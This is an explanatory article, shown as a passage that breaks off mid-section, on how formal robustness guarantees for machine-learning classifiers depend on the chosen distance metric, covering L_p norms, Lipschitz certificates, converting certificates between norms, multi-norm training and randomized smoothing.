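# How Much Safety Guarantees Depend on the Choice of Distance Metric

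## What a distance metric is and where it enters a safety guarantee

A distance metric is a rule that assigns a number to how far apart two things are, whether those things are photographs, sentences, probability distributions or states of the world. Many formal safety guarantees in machine learning rest on one. They promise that some desirable property survives as long as a change stays small, and the distance settles which changes count as small. The common form is:

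> if d(x, x′) ≤ ε, then a property that holds at x also holds at x′.

Here x is the original, x′ the changed version, d the distance, and ε the radius, the largest distance that the promise covers. Four kinds of guarantee take this form, some more loosely than others:

- A robustness certificate promises that a model's prediction stays the same for every input within a stated distance of a given input.
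- A distribution-shift bound, such as those in *Concave Certificates* (2026), limits how much a model's average loss can rise when the data come from a distribution near the original one.
- A generalization bound based on Lipschitz constants or flatness limits the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on fresh data, using how sharply the model or its loss responds to small changes.
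- An impact measure penalizes an AI agent for how far its actions move the world from a baseline, on the assumption that a small move does little harm.

### The choices inside the common form

A robustness guarantee has no meaning until someone chooses a space, a distance, a radius and a property. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on neural networks with built-in robustness guarantees, starts with the first two. Together they form a metric space, which is a set 𝒳 with a distance d on it. A classifier f (a model that gives each input one label from a fixed list) is then ε-robust at x if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in 𝒳 with d(x, x′) ≤ ε. The main theorem is about vectors and the L_p norms defined below, but the tutorial notes that the derivation doesn't require such a norm or image inputs. For text, the radius can be a number of edits.

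Distance and radius together fix the threat model, meaning the set of changes that the guarantee's author assumes an attacker can make. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) showed that a comparison between models at one radius may not hold at a slightly larger or smaller one. The radius alone also conveys little, because the region within distance 2 of an input may contain every other sample in the dataset or none, as Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*.

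For a classifier, the property is usually that the label stays the same. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) instead checked that a network's numerical output changes by no more than a fixed amount whenever the input changes by less than ε. This requires a second distance, measured between outputs.

The order of these choices matters too. *Adversarial Examples and Metrics* (Döttling, Grosse and colleagues, 2020) constructs a classification problem that a small model can solve robustly if its designer knows the attacker's metric before training, but that no small model can solve robustly if the attacker picks the metric afterwards. In a simplified version, each input holds three encrypted copies of its label, each under a different key. Every metric available to the attacker protects two of the copies, because altering either would move the input further than the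 attack allows. The keys are so long that a small model can store only one. A designer who knows the metric stores the key to a protected copy. An attacker who chooses the metric later can pick one that leaves that copy unprotected and replace it with an encryption of the wrong label. A model large enough to store all three keys can take a majority vote, which makes it robust under all of these metrics. The problem is artificial and the proof needs cryptographic assumptions, so the result shows that not knowing the metric can prevent a small model from being robust, but it doesn't measure the effect for ordinary images.

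### Metrics, norms and balls on two pixels

An image of two pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, is enough to illustrate the definitions. Let x = (0.5, 0.5) and x′ = (0.8, 0.9), so the pixels change by 0.3 and 0.4.

A metric is a distance that is zero only between identical things, is the same in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality: going from x to z by way of y is never shorter than going directly. The usual way to get one for images is to take the size of the change x′ − x under a norm. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, define the L_p family as

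‖z‖_p = (|z₁|^p + … + |z_d|^p)^(1/p) for 1 ≤ p < ∞, and ‖z‖_∞ = the largest |z_i|.

L_1 adds the absolute changes, which gives 0.7 for the two images. L_2 is Euclidean length, √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. L_∞ is the largest single change, 0.4. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner listed L_0, L_2 and L_∞ as the field's three common distances. L_0 counts the altered pixels, two in this example. It is a metric but not strictly a norm, because doubling a change does not double the count.

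The ball of radius ε around x is the set of all inputs within distance ε of x. On a graph with one pixel on each axis, the L_1 ball is a diamond, the L_2 ball is a disc and the L_∞ ball is a square. At ε = 0.45, x′ is inside the square but outside the diamond and the disc, so a guarantee of radius 0.45 covers the change from x to x′ under the L_∞ norm but not under the other two.

A pseudometric is like a metric, except that it may give distance zero to two different things. For example, the difference in average brightness between (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2) is zero, although each pixel differs by 0.6. *Kernel of Partition Paths* (2026), which studies models made of many decision trees, contains a certificate that uses a pseudometric. Its distance depends on which of the trees' splits separate two inputs, so inputs on the same side of every split are at distance zero. The paper warns against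 confusing the certificate with robustness to L_p changes. The two differ because an input just beside a split can cross it with a change that is tiny in any L_p norm.

A divergence measures the difference between probability distributions, but it need not be symmetric or satisfy the triangle inequality. The best known is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(P‖Q) = Σ P ln(P/Q). If the two pixels are treated as shares of the image's total light, the KL divergence from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1) is 0.51, and in the other direction it is 0.37. From (0.5, 0.5) to (0.99, 0.01) it is 1.61, yet the divergences from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1) and from there to (0.99, 0.01) add up to only 0.66. A guarantee stated in KL divergence must therefore specify a direction, and adding the divergences of two steps does not give an upper bound on the total divergence, whereas with a metric it would.

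### Lipschitz constants and certificates

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can stretch distances. Luo and colleagues write the condition as ‖f(u) − f(v)‖_q ≤ K_{p→q} ‖u − v‖_p, where the subscripts show that the constant depends on the input and output norms as well as on the function. For example, the total brightness of a two-pixel image is s(x) = x₁ + x₂. Raising both pixels by 0.1 raises s by 0.2. The size of the input change is 0.1 in L_∞, about 0.14 in L_2 and 0.2 in L_1, so s stretches it by a factor of 2, √2 or 1, respectively. No other input change gives a larger factor in any of these norms, so these are the Lipschitz constants of s.

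A certificate is a proof that a model's prediction stays the same for every input within a stated radius of a given input. (Brau and colleagues use the word for the radius.) Deriving one from a known Lipschitz constant takes little extra work. Suppose a classifier labels an image "bright" when s is at least 0.6. For the image (0.5, 0.5), s exceeds the threshold by 0.4. Dividing this margin by the Lipschitz constant gives a radius within which the label cannot change.

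| Norm | Distance from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.9) | Lipschitz constant of s | Certified radius at (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L_1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.4 |
| L_2 | 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.28 |
| L_∞ | 0.4 | 2 | 0.2 |

The classifier and the image are the same in every row. With many labels, the theorem in *Lipschitz Thinking* divides the gap between the two highest scores by L · 2^(1/q), where L is the Lipschitz constant of the scores and 1/p + 1/q = 1. For L_2, the extra factor 2^(1/q) is √2.

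The guarantee described so far is local, because it covers a single input x. Cullen and colleagues contrast it with a global version, which covers every pair of inputs within ε of each other. If every such pair had to share a label, a classifier on a connected space would have to give all inputs the same label, since a chain of steps no longer than ε links any two of them. The global version therefore lets the model abstain on some inputs, which form a buffer at least ε wide between regions with different labels.

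Neither version establishes that the label is right. Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate shows a prediction to be stable, and that a confidently wrong model stays confidently wrong throughout the ball. Cullen and colleagues give the extreme case of a useless classifier that returns the same class with the same confidence everywhere and so earns a certificate at every input. Researchers partly address this by reporting robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model labels correctly and robustly at a fixed ε. This measure checks the label only at the centre of the ball, not whether the correct label changes elsewhere inside it.

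### When two distances agree

Replacing one distance with another preserves the existence of a guarantee and, up to a constant factor, its size if the two distances are bilipschitz equivalent. Distances d₁ and d₂ are bilipschitz equivalent if there are fixed positive constants c and C such that c·d₁ ≤ d₂ ≤ C·d₁ for every pair of points. A certificate of radius R in d₂ then gives one of radius at least R/C in d₁, with the same C at every input, and a function with a finite Lipschitz constant under one distance has a finite one under the other. All the L_p norms with p ≥ 1 are related in this way on any fixed number of pixels; for two pixels, L_∞ ≤ L_1 ≤ 2·L_∞. However, a larger C makes the converted certificate less useful, and for L_p norms C can grow with the number of pixels.

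Two distances agree in a weaker sense, called topological equivalence, when the same sequences converge under both. For example, exclude pixels of zero brightness, measure each pixel's change by the absolute value of the logarithm of the ratio between its old and new brightness, and take the largest change as the distance. A sequence of images converges under this distance exactly when it converges under L_∞. But a log radius of 0.1 lets a pixel at brightness 1 darken by about 0.095, and a pixel at brightness 0.01 by only about 0.00095. This allowance shrinks toward zero as brightness does, so no constant C bounds the ratio between the two distances for all images.

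Replacing a distance with a topologically equivalent one preserves continuity and the existence of some positive radius at a given input. It can still change the size of that radius or leave a function without a finite Lipschitz constant, and a single radius that works for all inputs under one distance may have no counterpart under the other. Even taking the square root of a distance can break a Lipschitz bound. The certificate in *Kernel of Partition Paths* is Lipschitz in the square root of the path distance between inputs, so cutting the path distance to a quarter only halves the bound on how far the output can move.

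### Three senses of "arbitrary"

Critics often call the choice of metric arbitrary. They may mean any of at least three different complaints, and answering one may not answer the others.

One complaint about L_p distances is that they depend on units or coordinates. Changing the unit of every coordinate by the same factor is harmless, because ε can be rescaled to match. For example, storing pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 multiplies every L_p distance by 255. But changing the unit of a single coordinate alters the shape of the ball, and adjusting ε can't undo that. The problem is easy to miss with images, because pixels share a natural unit, but it matters for a bank's table of customers with age in years and income in dollars. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) describes a further mismatch between numbers and categories. If a table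 encodes a category as a row of zeros with a single 1, any switch of category is a change of √2 in L_2, however alike the two categories are, while a numerical change that fools the model just as well can be much smaller. A systematic review, *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), also judges L_p limits less effective for tables than for images.

A second complaint is that researchers chose the distance because the mathematics is easy. In the two-pixel example, the worst change can be worked out by hand. Under L_1 the attacker can do no better than putting the whole change on one pixel, and under L_∞ the attacker darkens both equally. There is no such formula for human judgements of similarity. Döttling and colleagues wrote that there is "something arbitrary about fixing a metric such as the euclidean metric", since it may not capture every perceptible change.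 Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, observe that work on attacks regularly defaults to p = 1, 2 or ∞ without further investigation, and that the choice of ε is often arbitrary too. They attacked nine image models on four datasets with values of p between 1 and 2, and found the best balance between sparse and smooth changes at p between 1.3 and 1.5, with the optimum varying by model and dataset. Sparsity and smoothness are only proxies for what people notice, so this doesn't prove that 1.4 is the right exponent, but it suggests that researchers use the usual exponents because they are convenient.

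The most important complaint for safety is that nobody has tested the link between the distance and harm. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) accepted that a sufficiently small L_p change is invisible, but objected that a subtle change need not be small in L_p. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel looks subtle to a person but, for most images, is a large change in any L_p metric. In the two-pixel image, if (0, 1) is a piece of a fine stripe pattern, a one-pixel shift turns it into (1, 0), which is as far away as the space allows under L_1, L_2 and L_∞. They also doubted that real attackers care about staying inside a ball, since someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. At the time they knew of no applied work that used the standard L_p rules to secure a real system and analysed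 its actual threats. Seven years later, Cullen and colleagues made a similar case. They noted that L_p threat models are unlikely to cover rotations and translations, and that an attacker who works in a different norm from the certificate's may evade the certificate.

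## Converting a guarantee from one norm to another

Any two L_p norms with p ≥ 1 are within a constant factor of each other, so a certificate in one always implies a certificate in every other. But for ordinary photographs, the converted radius is often too small for the certificate to be useful.

### The norm inequalities

Let x be a change to an input with d coordinates, such as the d colour values of an image. Its L_2 and L_∞ sizes satisfy

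> ‖x‖_∞ ≤ ‖x‖_2 ≤ √d · ‖x‖_∞.

Both inequalities follow from ‖x‖_2² = x₁² + … + x_d². The largest term in this sum is ‖x‖_∞² and no term is negative, so the sum is at least ‖x‖_∞². There are d terms, so the sum is at most d · ‖x‖_∞². Neither inequality can be tightened, because a change to a single coordinate has the same size in both norms, and a change that moves every coordinate equally is √d times larger in L_2 than in L_∞.

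For any exponents 1 ≤ p ≤ r ≤ ∞, with 1/∞ read as 0, the general version is

> ‖x‖_r ≤ ‖x‖_p ≤ d^(1/p − 1/r) · ‖x‖_r.

To prove the left-hand inequality, we can rescale x so that ‖x‖_p = 1. Every coordinate is then at most 1 in absolute value, so |x_i|^r ≤ |x_i|^p for each i because r is larger than p, and therefore ‖x‖_r is at most 1. The right-hand inequality holds because the power mean of a fixed list of numbers, (average of |x_i|^p)^(1/p), never decreases as p increases.

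A certificate of radius R in L_r also holds with radius R in L_p, because any change of L_p size at most R also has L_r size at most R. Converting a certificate from L_p to L_r divides the radius by d^(1/p − 1/r), which is √d from L_2 to L_∞ and d from L_1 to L_∞.

### What the conversion costs on images

Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d = 3,072 and √d is about 55.4. An L_2 certificate of radius 0.5 therefore guarantees an L_∞ radius of about 0.009, or 2.3/255. (Researchers write L_∞ radii as fractions of 255 because image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255.) Researchers often test CIFAR-10 models at an L_∞ radius of 8/255, more than three times as large.

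ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs, which models usually take as images of 224 × 224 pixels, so d = 150,528 and √d is about 388. The same L_2 radius of 0.5 converts to an L_∞ radius of only 0.33/255. This is less than one step, so if the attacker has to produce an ordinary image file, the converted ball contains only the original image. The L_2 certificate still covers a change of one step to any 16,000 of the colour values, about 11% of them.

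In the other direction, an L_∞ certificate of radius 8/255 guarantees an L_2 radius of only 8/255, or 0.031, whatever the size of the image, because a change to a single colour value leaves the L_∞ ball as soon as it exceeds 0.031. The ball extends much further in some other directions. On CIFAR-10, changing every colour value by 8/255 gives an L_2 change of 1.74. Converting a certificate to the other norm and back doesn't restore the original radius. On CIFAR-10, an L_2 radius of 0.5 becomes 0.009 in L_∞, and then 0.009 in L_2.

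The loss applies to the strongest recent certificates too. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built networks with one to two billion parameters and certified them only in L_2. At a radius of 1 on ImageNet, their certified accuracy was up to 8 percentage points higher than that of earlier Lipschitz-based models. Certified accuracy is like robust accuracy, but counts only inputs with a certificate of the stated radius. For an image with 150,528 colour values, an L_2 radius of 1 converts to 0.66/255 in L_∞, still less than one step. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports a similar gap between L_2 certificates and L_∞ threats for network traffic.

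A converted certificate can be the best one available. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), converting L_2 certificates from randomized smoothing, which averages a model's predictions over noisy copies of the input, has given state-of-the-art certified robustness in L_∞. In other cases, certifying directly in the target metric works better. In *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional L_p Threat Models*, Levine and Feizi (2022) studied exponents between 0 and 1, which count a change concentrated on a few pixels as smaller than the same total change spread over many. They bounded the Lipschitz constant directly in the sum of |x_i − y_i|^p and obtained better certificates than they could by converting an L_1 certificate with norm inequalities.

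### How the ranking of two classifiers can reverse

The factor √d is a worst case. If an input lies at L_2 distance R from a classifier's decision boundary, its L_∞ distance can be anything from R/√d to R, depending on the classifier. Two classifiers that look equally robust in L_2 can therefore differ greatly in L_∞.

Linear classifiers are the easiest case because a formula gives an input's exact distance from the decision boundary. Suppose a classifier picks its label by the sign of w·x + b, and let m be the absolute value of this score at some input. A change δ alters the score by w·δ, and by Hölder's inequality |w·δ| is at most ‖w‖_q · ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The attacker therefore needs a change of L_p size at least m/‖w‖_q. A change of exactly this size reaches the boundary if, as in the two-pixel example, the attacker puts it all on the coordinate with the largest weight under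 L_1, or spreads it equally over all coordinates under L_∞. Under L_2, the best direction is along w.

Take d = 10,000 and m = 1. A "one-pixel" classifier has weights (1, 0, …, 0), and an "averaging" classifier has weights (0.01, …, 0.01).

| Norm of the attack | Distance for the one-pixel classifier | Distance for the averaging classifier |
|---|---|---|
| L_1 | 1 | 100 |
| L_2 | 1 | 1 |
| L_∞ | 1 | 0.01 |

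The two classifiers are equally robust in L_2. The one-pixel classifier is 100 times more robust in L_∞, because changing the other 9,999 pixels doesn't help an L_∞ attacker. The averaging classifier is 100 times more robust in L_1, because no single pixel has much influence on it. Which classifier is safer therefore depends on how an attacker distributes changes across the pixels.

Which of two trained networks is more robust can also depend on the norm. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* used strong attacks to compare two CIFAR-10 networks, one trained with a method aimed at L_2 changes and the other with a method meant to protect against all L_p norms. The L_2 network was more robust at an L_∞ radius of 2/255 and less robust at an L_2 radius of 0.1, both typical radii in the literature. The spacing of a dataset depends on the norm as well.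 In the paper's samples, the closest pair of differently labelled images is 0.88 apart in L_∞ for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 0.27 apart for Tiny ImageNet. In L_2 the order is reversed, with 3.03 for MNIST and 5.24 for Tiny ImageNet, partly because Tiny ImageNet images have more colour values over which differences can add up.

### Robustness curves

Comparisons at one radius show only part of this. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* found that 12 of 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020 gave results for only a single radius. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer had proposed plotting the whole range of radii instead in *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019). For each radius ε, a robustness curve shows the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong after the worst change of size ε or less.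 At ε = 0, this share equals the ordinary error rate.

The curve removes the dependence on ε but not the dependence on the norm. For one linear classifier, this dependence is mild. Every distance has the form |w·x + b|/‖w‖_q, so changing the norm multiplies all distances by the same constant and only rescales the curve along the ε axis. With two linear classifiers, the scaling factors can differ, so the curves may cross in L_2 but not in L_∞.

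With a curved boundary, even a single classifier's curve can change shape between norms. Göpfert and colleagues used the classifier sign(x₁² − x₂), whose boundary is a parabola, and chose inputs that all lie at L_2 distance 1 from it. Suppose half of the data sits at (0, −1) and half at (1.21, −0.46). The first point is directly below the bottom of the parabola, at distance 1 in L_1, L_2 and L_∞. The second also has L_2 distance 1, but the nearest part of the boundary is in a diagonal direction, so its distance is 0.71 in L_∞ and 1.41 in L_1. In L_2 the curve jumps from 0 to 1 at ε = 1. It climbs in two steps in the other norms, at 0.71 and 1 in L_∞ and at 1 and 1.41 in L_1, so stretching the L_2 curve along the ε axis cannot reproduce either of them.

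For every classifier, the L_∞ curve is never below the others, because at equal ε the L_∞ ball contains all the other L_p balls. An L_∞ certificate still doesn't make certificates in the other norms unnecessary, since it guarantees them only up to the same ε, and the L_1 and L_2 radii that researchers care about are much larger than the L_∞ ones.

### What certificates in two norms give together

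A classifier may have a certificate of radius ε₁ in L_1 and another of radius ε_∞ in L_∞ at the same input. If one ball contains the other, the smaller certificate adds nothing. *Provable robustness against all adversarial L_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (Croce and Hein, 2019) therefore considers the case ε_∞ < ε₁ < d · ε_∞, where neither ball contains the other, and derives what the two certificates together imply for the norms in between.

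Converting each certificate separately and keeping the better result gives an L_p radius of max(ε_∞, ε₁/d^(1 − 1/p)). This wastes some information, because a change that escapes both balls must have an L_1 size above ε₁ and an L_∞ size above ε_∞ at the same time. The smallest L_p size of such a change is

> (ε_∞^p + (ε₁ − ε_∞)^p / (d − 1)^(p−1))^(1/p),

which is the exact radius for an arbitrary classifier. In high dimensions it is hardly better than the separate conversions.

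For a linear classifier the two certificates imply much more. Its boundary is a flat surface, and if both balls are on one side of a flat surface, so is every point on a straight line between them. The label is therefore constant on the convex hull of the two balls, the smallest convex set that contains both. Croce and Hein proved that the largest L_p ball inside the hull has radius

> ε₁ / (ε₁/ε_∞ − α + α^q)^(1/q),

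where α is the fractional part of ε₁/ε_∞ and 1/p + 1/q = 1. The number of pixels does not appear in this formula. For L_2 the radius is approximately √(ε₁ · ε_∞), the geometric mean of the two.

Their CIFAR-10 experiments used ε₁ = 2 and ε_∞ = 2/255, and for these values the L_2 radii are:

| Reasoning | L_2 radius |
|---|---|
| Each certificate converted separately | 0.036 |
| Both together, any classifier | 0.037 |
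| Both together, linear classifier | 0.125 |

Neural networks built from ReLU units (which output zero for a negative input and otherwise pass the input on) are piecewise linear. The input space splits into polytopes, and the scores are linear inside each one. For both L_1 and L_∞, Croce and Hein measured the distance from an input to the nearest wall of its polytope and to the nearest decision boundary, then put the smaller distance into the formula. This gives a proof for every p ≥ 1. The argument fails outside the polytope, where the boundary could bend into the gap between the two balls. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single L_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021) therefore calls the hull radius a "rule of thumb" for what to expect from a ReLU network.

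Croce and Hein also trained networks to push the walls and the decision boundaries away from the training images in both norms. On CIFAR-10, they could certify correct labels for 35.4% of the test images in all three balls (L_1 radius 2, L_2 radius 0.1, L_∞ radius 2/255). With ten other training methods, they could certify at most 2%. A lower certified percentage does not necessarily mean that a network is less robust. They could not certify any images for a network with ordinary adversarial training in L_∞ (training on attacked images), but their attacks raised its error to only 52.5%, compared with 63.8% for their own network.

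### Trade-offs between norms

A classifier cannot always be robust in two norms at once. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved this for a simple classification problem in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature x₀ equals y with some fixed probability of at least a half and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak. Each is normally distributed with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is a constant divided by √d.

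Two natural classifiers for this problem resemble the one-pixel and averaging classifiers above. The first uses only the sign of x₀. It is safe against any L_∞ change below 1, but an L_1 change just over 1 can flip it. The second uses the sign of the sum of the weak features. It is safe against L_1 changes up to the order of √d, but an L_∞ attacker can defeat it by shifting every weak feature by 2η. For example, if d = 10,000 and η = 0.02, the second classifier is right 97.7% of the time, and a shift of 0.04 per feature makes it wrong just as often.

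No classifier can avoid this problem. Suppose the L_∞ attacker has radius 2η and the L_1 attacker has radius 2. Starting from an input with label +1, the L_∞ attacker shifts all the weak features down by 2η, so that they match the weak features of label −1. Starting from an input with label −1, the L_1 attacker flips x₀, so that it matches the x₀ of label +1. The two attacks produce inputs with exactly the same distribution but different correct labels, so any answer the classifier gives is wrong for one of them. The same holds with the labels exchanged. The classifier's error rate, averaged over the two attacks, is therefore at least 50%, which is no better than always giving the same answer. The theorem shows that a trade-off can be unavoidable, but it doesn't prove this for real images, which are distributed differently.

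Tramèr and Boneh also tested for a trade-off between norms on CIFAR-10, using attacks rather than certificates. A network trained against L_∞ attacks of radius 4/255 kept an accuracy of 71.0% under such attacks, but only 16.4% when the attacker could also choose an L_1 change of up to 2000/255. Training on the worse of the two attacks raised accuracy against this choice of attacks to 61.1%. Without any trade-off, accuracy could have reached 66.2%, the result for a separate network trained and tested on L_1 alone. On MNIST, gradient-based attacks in L_1 and L_2 made the L_∞-trained network look more robust than it was, which cannot happen with a certificate. The network had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold, which left these attacks no gradient to follow, so they failed where gradient-free attacks succeeded.

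They also considered an attacker who spends part of the budget on L_1 changes and the rest on L_∞ changes. These mixtures form the convex hull of the two balls, so mixing gains nothing against a linear classifier, for the reason that Croce and Hein used. Mixing gained little against the CIFAR-10 network, whose accuracy fell only from 61.1% to 58.0%. But when the attacker mixed L_∞ changes with small rotations and shifts, the accuracy of a network trained against both fell from 65.7% to 56.0%. Separate guarantees for pixel changes and for rotations do not provide a guarantee for the two combined.

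### Certified training for several norms

Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024), in *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, tried to train networks that can be certified in several norms. Their framework, CURE, bounds a network's outputs under L_2 and L_∞ changes and trains on the worse of the two. It also brings the two sets of bounds closer together on images that the network already certifies, so that training for one norm does less damage to robustness in the other. CURE-Scratch trains a new network this way, while CURE-Finetune starts from an L_∞-trained one. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results in percent, first the accuracy on unchanged images and then the certified accuracies.

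| Training | Unchanged images | L_∞, 8/255 | L_2, 0.5 | L_1, 1.0 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L_∞ only | 51.8 | 36.3 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| L_2 only | 78.6 | 0.0 | 56.5 | 75.8 | 0.0 |
| CURE-Scratch | 49.5 | 34.2 | 28.1 | 32.0 | 26.3 |
| CURE-Finetune | 40.2 | 30.2 | 30.8 | 34.8 | 29.3 |

The failures of the single-norm networks are expected from the norm inequalities. An L_2 radius of 0.5 guarantees only 2.3/255 in L_∞, far short of 8/255, and an L_∞ radius of 8/255 guarantees only 0.031 in L_2, far short of 0.5. Multi-norm training recovers much of the missing certified robustness, but CURE-Finetune mislabels about 60% of the images before any attack. The best CURE variant raised the share of images with all three certificates from 38.5% to 70.5% on MNIST and from 12.9% to 23.5% on Tiny ImageNet.

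The 29.3% is lower than Croce and Hein's 35.4%, but the task is harder because the L_∞ radius is four times as large and the L_2 requirement no longer follows from the other two. Even for a linear classifier, certificates of 1.0 in L_1 and 8/255 in L_∞ would imply an L_2 radius of only 0.18, whereas Jiang and colleagues required 0.5.

Training for two norms also improved certified accuracy under changes that neither norm describes well. Jiang and colleagues certified their CIFAR-10 networks against rotations of up to 10 degrees and against two combinations of milder changes, such as a slight rotation with a slight shear. Average certified accuracy was 28.1% for the L_∞ network, 12.2% for the L_2 network and 32.9% for CURE-Scratch. However, a network trained for robustness to geometric changes lacked robustness across the L_p norms.

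## Why each certification method favours one norm

A certificate often uses the norm that its proof technique can handle, regardless of what changes an attacker might make. Checking exactly whether a ReLU network keeps its label throughout a ball is NP-complete, as Brau and colleagues note, so no known method does it efficiently for every network. Most certification methods therefore compute a lower bound on the safe radius by bounding a simpler quantity, such as the overlap between two noise distributions or how much a layer can stretch distances. This is usually much easier in one norm than in the others.

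### Randomized smoothing and the L_2 ball

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier f into a new classifier g. To label an input x, g adds Gaussian noise to x many times, runs f on every noisy copy and returns the most common label. The noise has mean zero and the same standard deviation σ in every coordinate. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, supposed that f gives a noisy copy of x the label A with probability at least p_A, and any other label with probability at most p_B. They proved that g then returns A for every input within L_2 distance

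> R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

of x. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

The proof searches for the worst possible f. Moving the input by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. With two labels, the only known fact about f is that it labels at least 90% of the original cloud A, so the question is how little of the moved cloud it could label A. The worst case is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. For this classifier, the share of votes for A after the move is

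> Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖_2/σ),

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖_2 is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A), or 0.64 in the example.

This expression depends on δ only through its L_2 length, because Gaussian noise is rotationally symmetric. The noise density at a point depends only on the point's Euclidean distance from the centre, so shifts of equal L_2 length change the distribution by the same amount, whatever their direction. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the vote shares alone cannot certify a larger region of any shape, because for every change with L_2 length greater than R, some classifier has the same vote shares at x but makes g switch its label. The certified region is therefore exactly an L_2 ball, so choosing Gaussian noise also determines the norm.

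Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. Sampling also limits the radius to 3.8σ, because even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the estimate only shows that p_A is at least 0.99993. More noise raises this limit but hides more of the image, which lowers accuracy.

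Smoothing is closely related to the Lipschitz certificates described earlier. Brau and colleagues point out that Φ⁻¹ of a label's vote share has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ in L_2, even if f has no finite Lipschitz constant. From this they derive R by dividing the gap between the two highest of these values by 2/σ.

### Choosing noise for L_1

Gaussian noise gives only L_2 balls, and according to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), researchers have generalized smoothing to certify regions of other shapes. A simple example is uniform noise, which suits L_1. Suppose that the noise in each coordinate is uniform between −λ and λ, so that the noisy copies fill a cube with sides of length 2λ. Moving x by v moves the cube, and the part of the old cube that lies outside the new one is at most

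> (|v₁| + … + |v_d|)/(2λ) = ‖v‖_1/(2λ)

of its volume. The share of votes for A can fall by no more than this. Starting from p_A, it stays above one half as long as ‖v‖_1 is less than 2λ(p_A − 1/2), which is the certified L_1 radius.

*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan et al., 2020) found that, for several norms, the best noise shape is the norm's Wulff crystal, a term from physics for the shape in which a crystal has the least surface energy. The Wulff crystal is a ball for L_2 and a cube for L_1. For L_∞ it is a rhombus in two dimensions, and in high dimensions a polytope so complex that sampling from it is hard. A ball approximates this polytope fairly well, and in the paper's experiments ball-shaped noise certified more images in L_∞ than cube-shaped noise did. The L_∞ ball is itself a cube, so matching the noise to the shape of the attacker's ball would be a mistake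 for this norm.

Their optimality result applies to inputs on which the vote is nearly tied. To show why this matters, the table uses their formula for the L_1 radius to compare three kinds of noise, all with a standard deviation of 0.5 per coordinate. Laplace noise, which has heavier tails than Gaussian noise, was the earlier choice for L_1.

| Noise | L_1 radius at p_A = 0.6 | at p_A = 0.9 | at p_A = 0.99 |
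|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.17 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Gaussian | 0.13 | 0.64 | 1.16 |
| Laplace | 0.08 | 0.57 | 1.38 |

Uniform noise is best when the vote is close and worst when it is nearly unanimous. A designer can also adjust the amount of noise. When Yang and colleagues picked the best noise level for each radius, uniform noise beat Laplace noise at every radius they reported. At an L_1 radius of 4 on ImageNet, certified accuracy was 25% with uniform noise and 14% with Laplace noise.

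### Why smoothing gives small L_∞ radii

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions would yield robustness guarantees for other L_p balls, as Gaussian noise does for L_2. In 2020, three papers showed that this is unlikely to work well for p > 2, and for L_∞ in particular.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, gave the shortest argument. They assumed that the noise is independent across coordinates, with the same distribution in each. Consider a classifier that looks only at the sum of the coordinates, much like the averaging classifier in the previous section. Independent noise partly cancels out in a sum, so it moves the sum by only about σ√d. An L_∞ attacker who raises every coordinate by ε moves the sum by εd. The attacker therefore wins once ε reaches a small multiple of σ/√d. A smoothing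 certificate has to hold for every f with the observed votes, including this one, so its radius cannot be larger. The general bound for p > 2 is

> R_p ≤ σ/(2√2) · d^(1/p − 1/2) · (1/√(1 − p_A) + 1/√p_B),

provided that p_A is at least one half.

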